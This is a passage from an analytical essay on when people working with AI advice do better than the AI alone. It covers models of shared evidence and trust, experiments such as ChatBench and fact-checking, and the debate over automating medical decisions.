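Kong and colleagues assigned each chatbot to a region by comparing measured accuracies, so the regions describe the results rather than predict them. The thresholds from their theorem could have been used to make a prediction. With complete neglect of overlap and a β of 0.285, the formula puts the start of automation at the point where GPT-4o is about 2.0 times as capable as the workers, or Llama about 1.8 times. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o was about five times as capable and Llama about four times. Both should have been well inside the automation region, but workers with Llama did as well as Llama's answers in the chat.

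The next table applies the model's accuracy formula to the same estimates, using the overlaps from the second method.

| | Formula, α = 0 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 67.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 88.4% |
| Workers with GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| Workers with Llama | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The formula predicts that workers with GPT-4o would score just under 4 points below GPT-4o alone, close to the measured gap of 3.3 points. It also predicts that workers with Llama would score about 4 points below Llama alone, but they scored 0.8 points above it. If the workers were fully aware of the overlap (α = 1) and β stayed the same, the formula would predict shortfalls of only 1 to 2 points, but both chatbots would still be in the automation region.

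Kong and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism in their appendix. They say the formula does not match the AIs' measured accuracies, so they report only the measured ones. They explain that the formula fails because the questions had four options instead of two, and because workers alone were right 61% of the time, so "right" and "wrong" were not equally likely. They estimated capability in a way that does not depend on the starting odds, and they add that the analysis does not depend on a literal pool of cues. These are fair defences of the trust estimates, but not of the thresholds, which depend on the same assumptions as the accuracy formula.

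The researchers' strongest evidence for the model is a calculation of why GPT-4o helped workers more than Llama did. GPT-4o raised accuracy by about 25 points, and Llama raised it by about 17. Kong and colleagues estimated what the difference would have been if workers had responded identically to both chatbots, given who was right in each case. They got about 93% of the actual difference (confidence interval 68% to 148%) and concluded that the AI's capability determined the result, while workers behaved much the same with both chatbots. This is convincing, but almost any theory would predict that people gain more from an AI that is right more often, and the calculation does not involve overlap or correlation neglect.

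ChatBench could not have confirmed the model's distinctive prediction that advice can do harm. At a β of 0.285, advice can do harm only if the overlap is above 0.86, and the highest overlap estimated by the second method for any subject and chatbot was 0.25. Both AIs were also more capable than the workers, and with even starting odds the model predicts harm only from an AI less capable than the worker. The overall results showed no harm, which is consistent with the model but equally consistent with a theory in which people never count evidence twice.

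The only hint of harm was on moral questions, where the model does not predict it. People were right 79% of the time alone and 72% to 74% with Llama, which scored 49% by itself. Neither drop is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.32), so this may be chance. If the harm is real, double-counting is unlikely to be the cause, because the estimated overlap on moral questions was zero. In the model, harm without overlap requires a β above 2, which means overtrust, but the researchers found undertrust. Some workers may have believed a confident wrong answer.

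A stronger test would use the model to predict results the researchers had not yet seen. They could estimate α and β from workers using one AI, measure the overlap of a second AI, and predict how accurate similar workers would be with it. ChatBench suggests this would be difficult for individual questions. Chang and colleagues tried to predict the accuracy of people using an AI from how often people and the AI each got the question right alone. For the answer-first group, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was only 0.55. Some of the error comes from having few answers per question, but how people talk to the AI probably matters too.

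### Newer experiments

Both chatbots in ChatBench date from 2024. Newer experiments compare people and AIs on the same questions, but they do not estimate awareness or trust as the MIT researchers define them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer from a group of people was correct on 49.9%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 15.5%, so people and the AI tended to fail on the same questions. This could mean that they shared evidence or that some questions were harder for everyone. The ChatBench estimates have the same ambiguity.

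Xu and colleagues then gave people help with the questions the AI was least confident about. Participants saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in the 122-question test set. People gained 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and had no significant gain where it was wrong. This is weak evidence of complementarity, because people were adopting the AI's good suggestions rather than catching its errors.

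In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people looked for answers in documents with help from AIs of three sizes. With every size, including the largest, they were more accurate than the same AI working alone. People using the largest AI did better than those using the smallest, but not significantly better than those using the middle one. Participants could also read the source documents and ask further questions, which let them check answers in ways that the MIT model does not describe.

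Of the newer experiments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) comes closest to the conditions the model needs, because people and AI were almost equally accurate. Groups of three people answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and the AI answered 65.3% correctly. The errors of people and AI had a correlation of 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between two AIs, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always choosing the right answer when either the people or the AI had it would have raised accuracy to about 77% or 78%.

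The AI's help sometimes raised people's accuracy and sometimes lowered it, but only by a few points. With even starting odds, the MIT model predicts that advice from an equally capable AI will help unless the AI has exactly the same evidence as the person. A reliable drop in accuracy under those conditions would count against the yes-or-no version of the model. To rule out uneven starting odds as the cause of a drop, researchers would need to know how common each answer was and what each person and the AI had concluded before the AI gave its advice.

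## Which remedies follow from the model, and have they worked?

The MIT researchers recommend choosing when to show an AI's advice, adjusting people's trust in it, training AIs on what people miss, and helping people to recognise repeated evidence. The first has the most experimental support. In the largest experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about produced nearly all the benefit, and showing its advice on the remaining cases added almost nothing.

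### Withholding, showing or automating

Under Kong and colleagues' rule, a hospital should withhold the advice if the AI's capability is below the lower threshold, show it if the capability is between the two thresholds, and let the AI decide alone if it is above the upper one. The rule is for people who ignore overlap, since a Bayes-rational person should always see the advice. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.9, the hospital would withhold the advice if the AI is right less than 73.6% of the time and automate the decision if it is right more than 76.8% of the time. Few hospitals could measure accuracy precisely enough to place an AI within such a narrow range, though a mistake near either threshold would do little harm.

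This rule sets one arrangement for a whole task, but an AI's confidence usually varies from case to case. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a method for choosing the arrangement case by case. They show people the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes and record how often people are right at each probability. The AI should decide at the probabilities where people are right less often than they would be by following it.

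They tested the method on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. In the first stage, 1,501 people each saw 30 statements with the AI's probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But the difference between them varied widely with the AI's confidence. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was closer to 0% or 100%. When it gave 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

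The researchers used these results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be. They then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Expected from first stage | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
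| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The last arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the advice on every statement. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. But once the AI was deciding the cases where its confidence was high, its advice on the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant.

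The radiology study led to a similar recommendation. According to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, unless someone can correct the mistakes radiologists make in using the AI, a hospital should usually give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still leave a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They assumed, without running a new experiment, that people would respond to a given probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they had to the same probability from GPT-4o.

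### The MIT researchers' objection

This method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message conveys. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption usually fails when people and the AI share evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues themselves describe an extreme case in which it fails. Suppose a person and an AI always reach the same conclusion. If the AI is unsure and reports 50%, she is unsure too, and is right half the time. Now suppose the AI is certain in every case, but its display shows only that half the statements are true. The display still gives each statement a 50% chance of being true, but she is now certain too, and is right every time.

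The objection matters little for the choice between showing the advice on a case and letting the AI decide it, because the first stage measured how often people were right with the advice at each probability. It matters more for predictions about hiding the advice, which the MIT researchers recommend for a weak AI. The method did underestimate how often people would be right without advice, predicting 67.3% when the actual figure was 68.9%. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

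The experiment was a poor test of when to withhold advice, because people's judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20 among statements with the same true answer). Since the AI was also more accurate than people alone, the MIT formulas imply an overlap of roughly 0.2 or less. With a trust of 1 and even starting odds, advice can do harm only when the overlap is above 0.5.

Showing participants the AI's probability also reduced their effort by about 10%, measured by the time they took and how often they looked things up. The MIT model leaves out this drawback because it treats a person's evidence as fixed. The lower effort had only a small estimated effect on the quality of their judgements.

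### When withholding advice helped

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) includes a dataset in which AI advice lowered accuracy. People who sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with an AI's prediction. The researchers trained a system to estimate, for each email, how likely people were to make a mistake with and without the advice. The system showed the advice only when the estimated chance of a mistake was lower with it.

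When the system could show advice on up to 30% of the emails, accuracy rose to about 81%. This figure comes from decisions that people had already made. For each email, the system chose whether to count the decision made with advice or the one made without it. The test set had only about 200 emails, so the gain over never showing advice was about four emails. On a set of noisy photographs, advice usually helped, raising accuracy from 77% to 85%, and the best rule for showing it selectively reached 86%.

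A simpler rule showed advice only on the emails that looked hardest to classify and never did better than showing none. The difficulty of a case does not indicate whether advice will help. For instance, a blurred X-ray is hard for a radiologist to read, but an AI may not help because it reads the same film.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live trials with 545 people, who each classified 20 emails or photographs. For some participants, the system decided when to show advice; the others could ask for it. On photographs, participants were right 80% of the time when the system chose and 77% when they chose (p = 0.025). On emails the figures were 82% and 83%, which was not a significant difference. The trials had no group that always saw the advice and no group that never did, so they cannot show whether limiting access to advice is worthwhile. The researchers also did not measure overlap,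 so the harm on emails could have come from double-counting, misplaced trust or something else.

### Adjusting trust

For someone who ignores overlap, the best level of trust is below 1 if the AI is weaker than she is and above 1 if it is stronger. A warning that the AI often makes mistakes could therefore help a specialist with a mediocre AI and harm a novice with an excellent one. Kong and colleagues recommend trying to raise trust mainly in strong AIs, because their simulated trust rule raised accuracy with GPT-4o but lowered it with Llama.

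Much of the earlier research tried to stop people from accepting bad advice. Amin and colleagues cite two papers from 2021. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, examines whether explanations help people and AIs do better together. Amin and colleagues conclude from this line of research that explanations do not seem to reduce over-reliance and may even increase it. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, found that "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. This means designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept advice, for example by giving their own answer first.

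Making people more reluctant to accept advice helps most when the AI is weak. It could do harm when the AI is strong, because many people already give the AI's evidence too little weight. In Kong and colleagues' analysis, ChatBench workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. All of them had answered before consulting the AI, but the analysis had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether answering first made them more attached to their own answers.

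In another of Zewe's examples, a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, so the interface could show her how uncertain the AI is and prompt her to look for other sources. In the MIT model, only the prompt would help, because other sources would give her new evidence, whereas she already sees the AI's probability and double-counts it anyway.

Finer detail about the AI's uncertainty made no difference in the fact-checking experiment. People who saw only one of three levels (24%, 57% or 81%) did as well as those who saw the exact probability. The earlier experiment with law school admission questions had a similar result.

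### Distrust or overconfidence?

People who give an AI too little weight may be overconfident in their own judgement rather than distrustful of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the judgements of people who saw the AI's probability with those of people who did not. They concluded that participants responded to the AI about as strongly as they should have, but much too strongly to their own evidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The researchers had not preregistered their comparison of judgements with and without the AI, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

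The MIT model has no setting for overconfidence in one's own evidence. This hardly matters when both answers start out equally likely, because the person's answer then depends only on the ratio of the weights she gives to her own evidence and to the AI's. If she gives her own evidence twice the weight it deserves, doubling her trust in the AI would produce the same answers as correcting her overconfidence. But when one answer is much more common than the other, doubling her trust has a drawback, because she would then give the base rate too little weight compared with both sources. She would be better off learning how often her confident judgements are wrong.

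The radiologists seem to have had the opposite problem. They gave their own evidence nearly full weight and the AI's only about a quarter. Reassurance about the AI might help them more than it would help the fact-checkers.

A designer could also change the probabilities the AI displays instead of trying to change how much people trust it. In the MIT model, doubling the AI's log-odds has the same effect as doubling a person's trust, so a 75% probability (odds of 3 to 1) would appear as 90% (9 to 1). For the radiologist with ten cues, whose best level of trust in the five-cue AI is one third, the designer would shrink 75% to 59%. Agarwal and colleagues considered exaggerating the AI's probabilities, but warned that the benefit could wear off as people learn that the numbers are not calibrated. The altered numbers would also mislead anyone who used them for another purpose, such as deciding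 whether to order a further scan.

How people receive advice may also affect their trust. In Giacchetta and colleagues' email trial, participants followed the AI 96% of the time when they had asked for its advice, but only 85% of the time when the system showed it unasked. Part of this gap could arise because people ask for help when they are unsure and therefore easier to persuade. If participants had accepted the AI's answer every time the system showed it, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%.

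### Training the AI on what people miss

Kong and colleagues prove that when a person ignores overlap, reducing it always raises the team's accuracy if the AI's capability stays the same. The table applies their formula to the radiologist with ten cues, who ignores the overlap, has a trust of 1, and is right 76.0% of the time when working alone.

| AI's cues | Cues she already has | AI alone | Team |
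|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 69.1% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 8 | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 65.1% | 79.0% |

The three-cue AI in the last row is the least accurate of the five, but all of its cues are new to her. It therefore helps her more than the ten-cue AI, which is as accurate as she is but uses only two cues that are new to her.

Amin and colleagues suggest reducing overlap through residual training, in which an AI learns to predict the part of the answer that human judgement leaves unexplained. For house prices, a developer would collect estate agents' valuations and the eventual sale prices, subtract each valuation from the sale price, and train the AI to predict the difference.

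Suppose agents allow correctly for a house's size and condition but undervalue houses near a planned railway station by $20,000. An AI trained on prices would learn the effects of all three, and an agent who treated its valuation as independent of her own would count size and condition twice. An AI trained on the differences between prices and agents' valuations would learn only the effect of the station. It would advise her to add $20,000, and she would be right to add the full amount. Residual training thus suits people who ignore the overlap between their information and the AI's, because it removes that overlap from the advice.

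The same method works for yes-or-no questions if the AI learns what to add to a person's log-odds. In the radiologist's case, a five-cue AI would ideally learn to ignore the four cues she already has and report only the fifth. The team's accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 77.1%, but the AI's own accuracy would fall from 69.1% to 58.8%. A hospital that chose between AIs by benchmark score would reject the more useful one. Amin and colleagues say that residual training can reduce overlap "while preserving accuracy", but this requires the AI to find enough new evidence to make up for the shared evidence it stops using.

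Residual training also fits an AI to the people whose judgements it learned from. If they were experienced radiologists, the AI would leave out the obvious shadow on the film, and a novice who missed it would get no help. Once agents had noticed that houses near the station sold for more, they would raise their own valuations, and adding the AI's $20,000 would count the station's effect twice. The developer would have to keep collecting unaided judgements and retraining the AI.

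The idea of training an AI to suit its human partner is older than the MIT papers. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar proposed it in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), which Kong and colleagues group with research on learning to defer. Amin and colleagues raise residual training in their conclusion, but neither they nor the November paper tested it. The 2025 paper on information complementarities supports the general principle, since AIs with more complementary information improved team performance more.

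Kong and colleagues expect overlap to change when developers use different training data, objectives or designs, but simply building a larger AI may not reduce it.

### Marking what is new

People can also learn to allow for repeated evidence, or an interface can point it out to them. For the radiologist with ten cues, knowing how much of the AI's evidence she already had would raise her accuracy from 75.8% to at most 76.3%. If the interface instead showed her which cue was new, she could count every cue once and reach 77.1%.

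Experiments offer encouraging but indirect evidence that these remedies work. A short hint removed most of the typical participant's error in Enke and Zimmermann's laboratory task, and telling people which information the algorithm used reduced errors in the product-demand experiment. But the radiologists knew that their AI had used only the X-ray, and they still seemed to count its evidence twice. A general statement about where an AI gets its information may therefore not be enough for experts working on real cases.

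An interface could instead mark which evidence is new to the user in each case. A radiologist could record her findings before seeing the AI's, and the software could then mark any AI findings missing from her notes. This would work only for evidence that both the radiologist and the AI can put into words. A radiologist may feel that a film looks wrong without being able to say why, and an AI that reads images may give a probability without listing any findings.

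A hospital should check how much people trust the AI before teaching them that its information overlaps with their own. Someone who double-counts the shared information and also distrusts a weak AI could become slightly less accurate if she corrected only the double-counting.

### What to measure first

Kong and colleagues ask for records of the person's judgement alone, the AI's judgement alone, their judgement together and the correct answer. The judgements should include a probability or another measure of confidence.

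| Records | What the analyst can estimate |
|---|---|
| Person alone and correct answer | Person's capability |
| AI alone and correct answer | AI's capability |
| Person alone, AI alone and correct answer | Overlap |
| All four, with one AI | Weights on the person's and the AI's evidence |
| All four, with two AIs that differ in overlap | Trust and awareness of overlap separately |

A hospital can start by running the AI on past cases, without showing anyone its advice, and counting disagreements. Kong and colleagues call a case exploitable if the AI is right and the person wrong, and dangerous if the reverse is true. In an invented example, 90 of 1,000 X-rays are exploitable and 60 are dangerous. The AI is then three percentage points more accurate than the radiologists, and radiologists who always knew when to follow it would gain nine points.

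The hospital needs a reliable way to establish the correct answers. Kong and colleagues suggest chest X-rays as a suitable application, with a panel of experts deciding the correct answers. But if the panel sees only the same film, a misleading shadow could fool the panel, the radiologist and the AI, and the hospital would record their shared mistake as correct. A later scan or the patient's outcome would be a better standard. The hospital should also measure unaided accuracy before staff get used to the AI, because their skills or persistence may decline once they rely on it.

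Detecting a small harm takes a large trial. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, people made about 16,000 judgements under each arrangement, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 percentage points. In the MIT model, that is also the largest loss of accuracy that double-counting can cause when trust is 1 and the starting odds are even. A hospital could use fewer cases if the same radiologists read the same films with and without the AI, several weeks apart.

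The hospital only has to compare measured accuracies to choose between the radiologist, the AI and the two working together as they do now. It needs estimates of overlap and trust to predict what would happen if it bought a different AI or trained its staff to use the current one differently.

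## Will a capable enough AI always do better alone?

A capable AI does not always do better alone, even in the MIT model. It depends on how much of the person's evidence the AI can obtain and on whether the person keeps misusing its advice. Both MIT papers nevertheless call automation inevitable as AI improves. In several recent medical experiments, strong AIs working alone matched or beat the doctors who used them, although the doctors still knew things the AIs did not.

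### The argument for inevitability

Kong and colleagues write that automation is inevitable as AI capability grows. Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for numerical estimates, on the condition that people do not get better at using AI. The argument needs four assumptions:

- The person and the AI share some evidence.
- The overlap stays the same as the AI improves.
- The person's biases stay the same.
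- The AI can keep gaining cues until it has all of the person's.

The AI would then eventually have all of the person's cues, and she would have nothing to add. The automation threshold lies below that point, so the AI starts to do better alone than the team does even before it has learned everything she knows.

A person and an AI probably share some evidence, since a radiologist and an AI often look at the same film. But if the overlap is small, the AI has to be far more capable than the person before it does better alone. With an overlap of 0.05 and a trust of 1, it has to be 10.9 times as capable. If the person is right 76.0% of the time, the AI has to be right 99.0% of the time.

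Constant overlap is a stronger assumption, because an AI might improve mainly by learning things the person does not know. For someone who ignores overlap and has a trust of 1, rearranging the condition for automation shows how much evidence the two must share before the AI does better alone:

λτ_A > (τ_H/2) × (1 + τ_H/τ_A)

The right side is always more than half of τ_H, so an AI with half of her evidence or less cannot outperform the team, however much else it learns. This no longer holds if her trust is below one half, as Kong and colleagues estimated for ChatBench workers.

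### Evidence the AI cannot reach

In the February paper, the AI cannot access some cues, so its capability cannot exceed the total worth of the cues it can access. For yes-or-no questions with even starting odds, the automation threshold is never below the person's capability, τ_H, so the AI never does best alone if its maximum capability is no higher than τ_H. Amin and colleagues' Proposition 5 gives the same result for numerical estimates.

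Suppose there are 100 cues about a diagnosis, each worth 0.02. A doctor has 50 of them, so her capability is 1. The AI can reach 50, including 10 of hers, which gives an overlap of 0.2. If she ignores the overlap and has a trust of 1, automation begins only when the AI's capability reaches 3.27, or about 163 cues. That can't happen here, because there are only 100 cues and the AI can never have more than 50.

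Now suppose new sensors and better records give the AI access to 90 cues, including 45 of the doctor's 50. The table compares the two cases, assuming the AI performs at its ceiling.

| | AI can reach 50 cues | AI can reach 90 cues |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| AI's highest capability | 1 | 1.8 |
| Capability at which automation begins | 3.27 | 1.62 |
| Doctor alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| AI alone | 76.0% | 82.9% |
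| Team, full neglect | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| Team, Bayes-rational doctor | 81.9% | 83.0% |

If the AI can get at most 90 cues, it does better alone than the team once it has 81 of them. Neither paper checks whether the maximum number of cues an AI can get is above the automation threshold. The answer depends on the task, and new equipment can change it.

### Do people's biases stay fixed?

A Bayes-rational person using the AI's advice is never less accurate than the AI alone. Automation in the model therefore comes from how people use advice, as both papers acknowledge. Using advice somewhat better only delays automation. In the example with 90 reachable cues, a doctor who allowed for half of the overlap would fall behind the AI at a capability of 1.69 instead of 1.62. If she kept ignoring the overlap, she would need a trust of at least 2.2 to keep up with the AI at its ceiling.

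People do change how they use an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. This fits the Max Planck researchers' finding that people come to follow a better AI more closely when they can learn from experience.

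Closer agreement is evidence that trust is not fixed, but it does not show that the radiologists understood overlap better or that their diagnoses improved. Patient mortality did not change. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them.

### Strong AIs and the doctors who use them

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians written questions and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions.

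The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. If these two rates stayed the same, any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time would do better alone, because a more accurate AI leaves the doctor fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones. This argument for automation is simpler than the MIT researchers' because it does not involve double-counting.

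The doctors still had something to contribute, because in 48 of the 736 decisions their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to follow would have been right 94% of the time. But the AI in this experiment used Llama-4 Scout, a fairly modest model. With GPT-5, the same system scored 93.0% on a larger set of similar questions, which leaves less for doctors to add.

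Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 US generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with access to any tool. Access to AI improved the plans, but doctors who used it still scored below leading AIs working alone.

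Many of the doctors made little use of GPT-5.4 and left out good recommendations it gave them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4. Part of that gain may come from the scoring, since a longer plan omits less and most serious errors in AI advice were omissions. Even so, the doctors must have included some useful steps that GPT-5.4 missed.

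Three other studies scored doctors alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that compared their reasoning with its own. *RareLens (2026)* counted a rare-disease case as a success only if every stage succeeded. In *EpiScreen (2026)*, junior and senior doctors looked for epilepsy in 300 patients' hospital records.

| Task | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
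|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Diagnosis, AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Diagnosis, clinician gives an opinion first | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| Rare-disease care | 0.8% | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Epilepsy, junior doctors | 79.3% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Epilepsy, senior doctors | 81.7% | 81.0% | 89.3% |

The AI alone had the highest score in the studies where it was much better than the doctors, though in the diagnosis trial its lead over clinicians who used AI was not statistically significant. In the epilepsy study, the doctors and the AI were about equally accurate, and together they did better than either alone. The MIT model predicts this pattern.

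The size of the epilepsy gain is more surprising. With even starting odds and no overlap, Kong and colleagues' formula gives the senior doctors and the AI a combined accuracy of 89.6%, almost exactly what they achieved. Yet both were judging the same records, so two readers can evidently draw on different parts of one document. The AI also highlighted the sentences behind its prediction, which may have shown the doctors details they had missed.

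Nearly all these experiments scored answers about cases, not patient outcomes. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians using AI, so its result is a reason for caution about assistance as well as automation.

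There is less evidence outside medicine. GPT-4o alone beat the ChatBench workers who used it, and the fact-checking researchers estimated that people would add almost nothing to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy.

### The case for automation

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla argued for automation in the medical journal *JAMA*, in an essay titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including questioning patients, diagnosing them and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills by relying on it. They think that having a doctor oversee and correct an AI that outperforms the doctor is likely to make care worse.

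The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts. But he doubts that AI can collect those facts itself, because patients usually don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary. In the MIT model, details that the AI fails to obtain in a consultation are cues out of its reach.

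*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the lay people in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms and lost information in doing so. They also cite a study in which actors played patients and expert physicians judged how well a Google AI and human doctors drew out the patient's complaint. The experts rated the AI favourably 97% of the time and the doctors 50%.

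Their best evidence comes from 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient. Overall, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's, so the AI had collected enough information by itself to do better than doctors who had its help.

Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists limitations of what appears to be the same study. The visits were virtual and mostly concerned simple respiratory or urinary complaints. The AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded. In a virtual visit, a doctor cannot examine the patient by hand, so she loses some of the evidence that only she could have obtained.

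Emanuel and Baker-Butler also say that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. If that is right, it is a strong argument for driverless cars. But the comparison does not show how well people would drive with advice from an AI as good as Waymo's, because these drivers have only simpler safety features.

The case for automation is stronger where the alternative is a long wait for a specialist. Wu and colleagues found that following an AI's recommendations could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of their cases, depending on the AI, compared with 37% for doing nothing. A less accurate AI could therefore still help patients who would otherwise get no advice.

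### Reasons other than accuracy

A hospital may have reasons to keep a doctor in the decision even if the AI alone is more accurate, such as the need for someone to answer for mistakes. According to the medical information service epocrates, regulation and liability are based on human supervision, and reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that, in its new framework, the American Medical Association insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

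Current rules may require a hospital to keep a doctor, but those rules don't make her decisions more accurate, and lawmakers can change them. Supervision can also become a formality. Wu and colleagues argue that people cannot keep reviewing every recommendation as AI systems produce more of them. If a doctor signs more decisions than she can check, she takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

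A person might also prevent rare disasters. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and a doctor corrects 5 of them but changes 10 right answers to wrong ones. She lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. She could still be worth keeping if the mistakes she corrects would have killed patients and the ones she introduces are minor. (The figures are invented.)

However, doctors do not reliably catch the most persuasive errors. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Omissions may be even harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. They made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests.

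A second AI could do some of this checking. Wu and colleagues found that having one AI review another's work reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model. Models from different companies did better together than models from a single company reviewing their own work, probably because the mixed groups' errors were less alike. A human reviewer would likewise be most useful if her mistakes differed from the AI's.

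Wachter's remaining objection is that doctors do much more for patients than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will still value that other work. A hospital could let an AI make the diagnosis and still have a doctor explain it, discuss the options and carry out any procedure.

Preserving doctors' skills is a reason to limit automation even where it works. The *JAMA* article treats the loss of skill as widening the AI's lead in the future, but a hospital can partly control that loss. In Kong and colleagues' formula, the automation threshold is proportional to the person's capability when overlap and trust stay the same. If doctors become 20% less capable, the threshold falls by 20%, and automation can become the better choice even if the AI hasn't improved.

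Hospitals would still need skilled doctors to step in when the AI failed or a new disease appeared, and to judge whether the next AI was any good. To stay in practice, doctors could diagnose some patients before seeing the AI's answer. If the AI is much more accurate, acting on the doctors' diagnoses would harm some patients, so the hospital could use those diagnoses only for practice and let the AI make the final decision.
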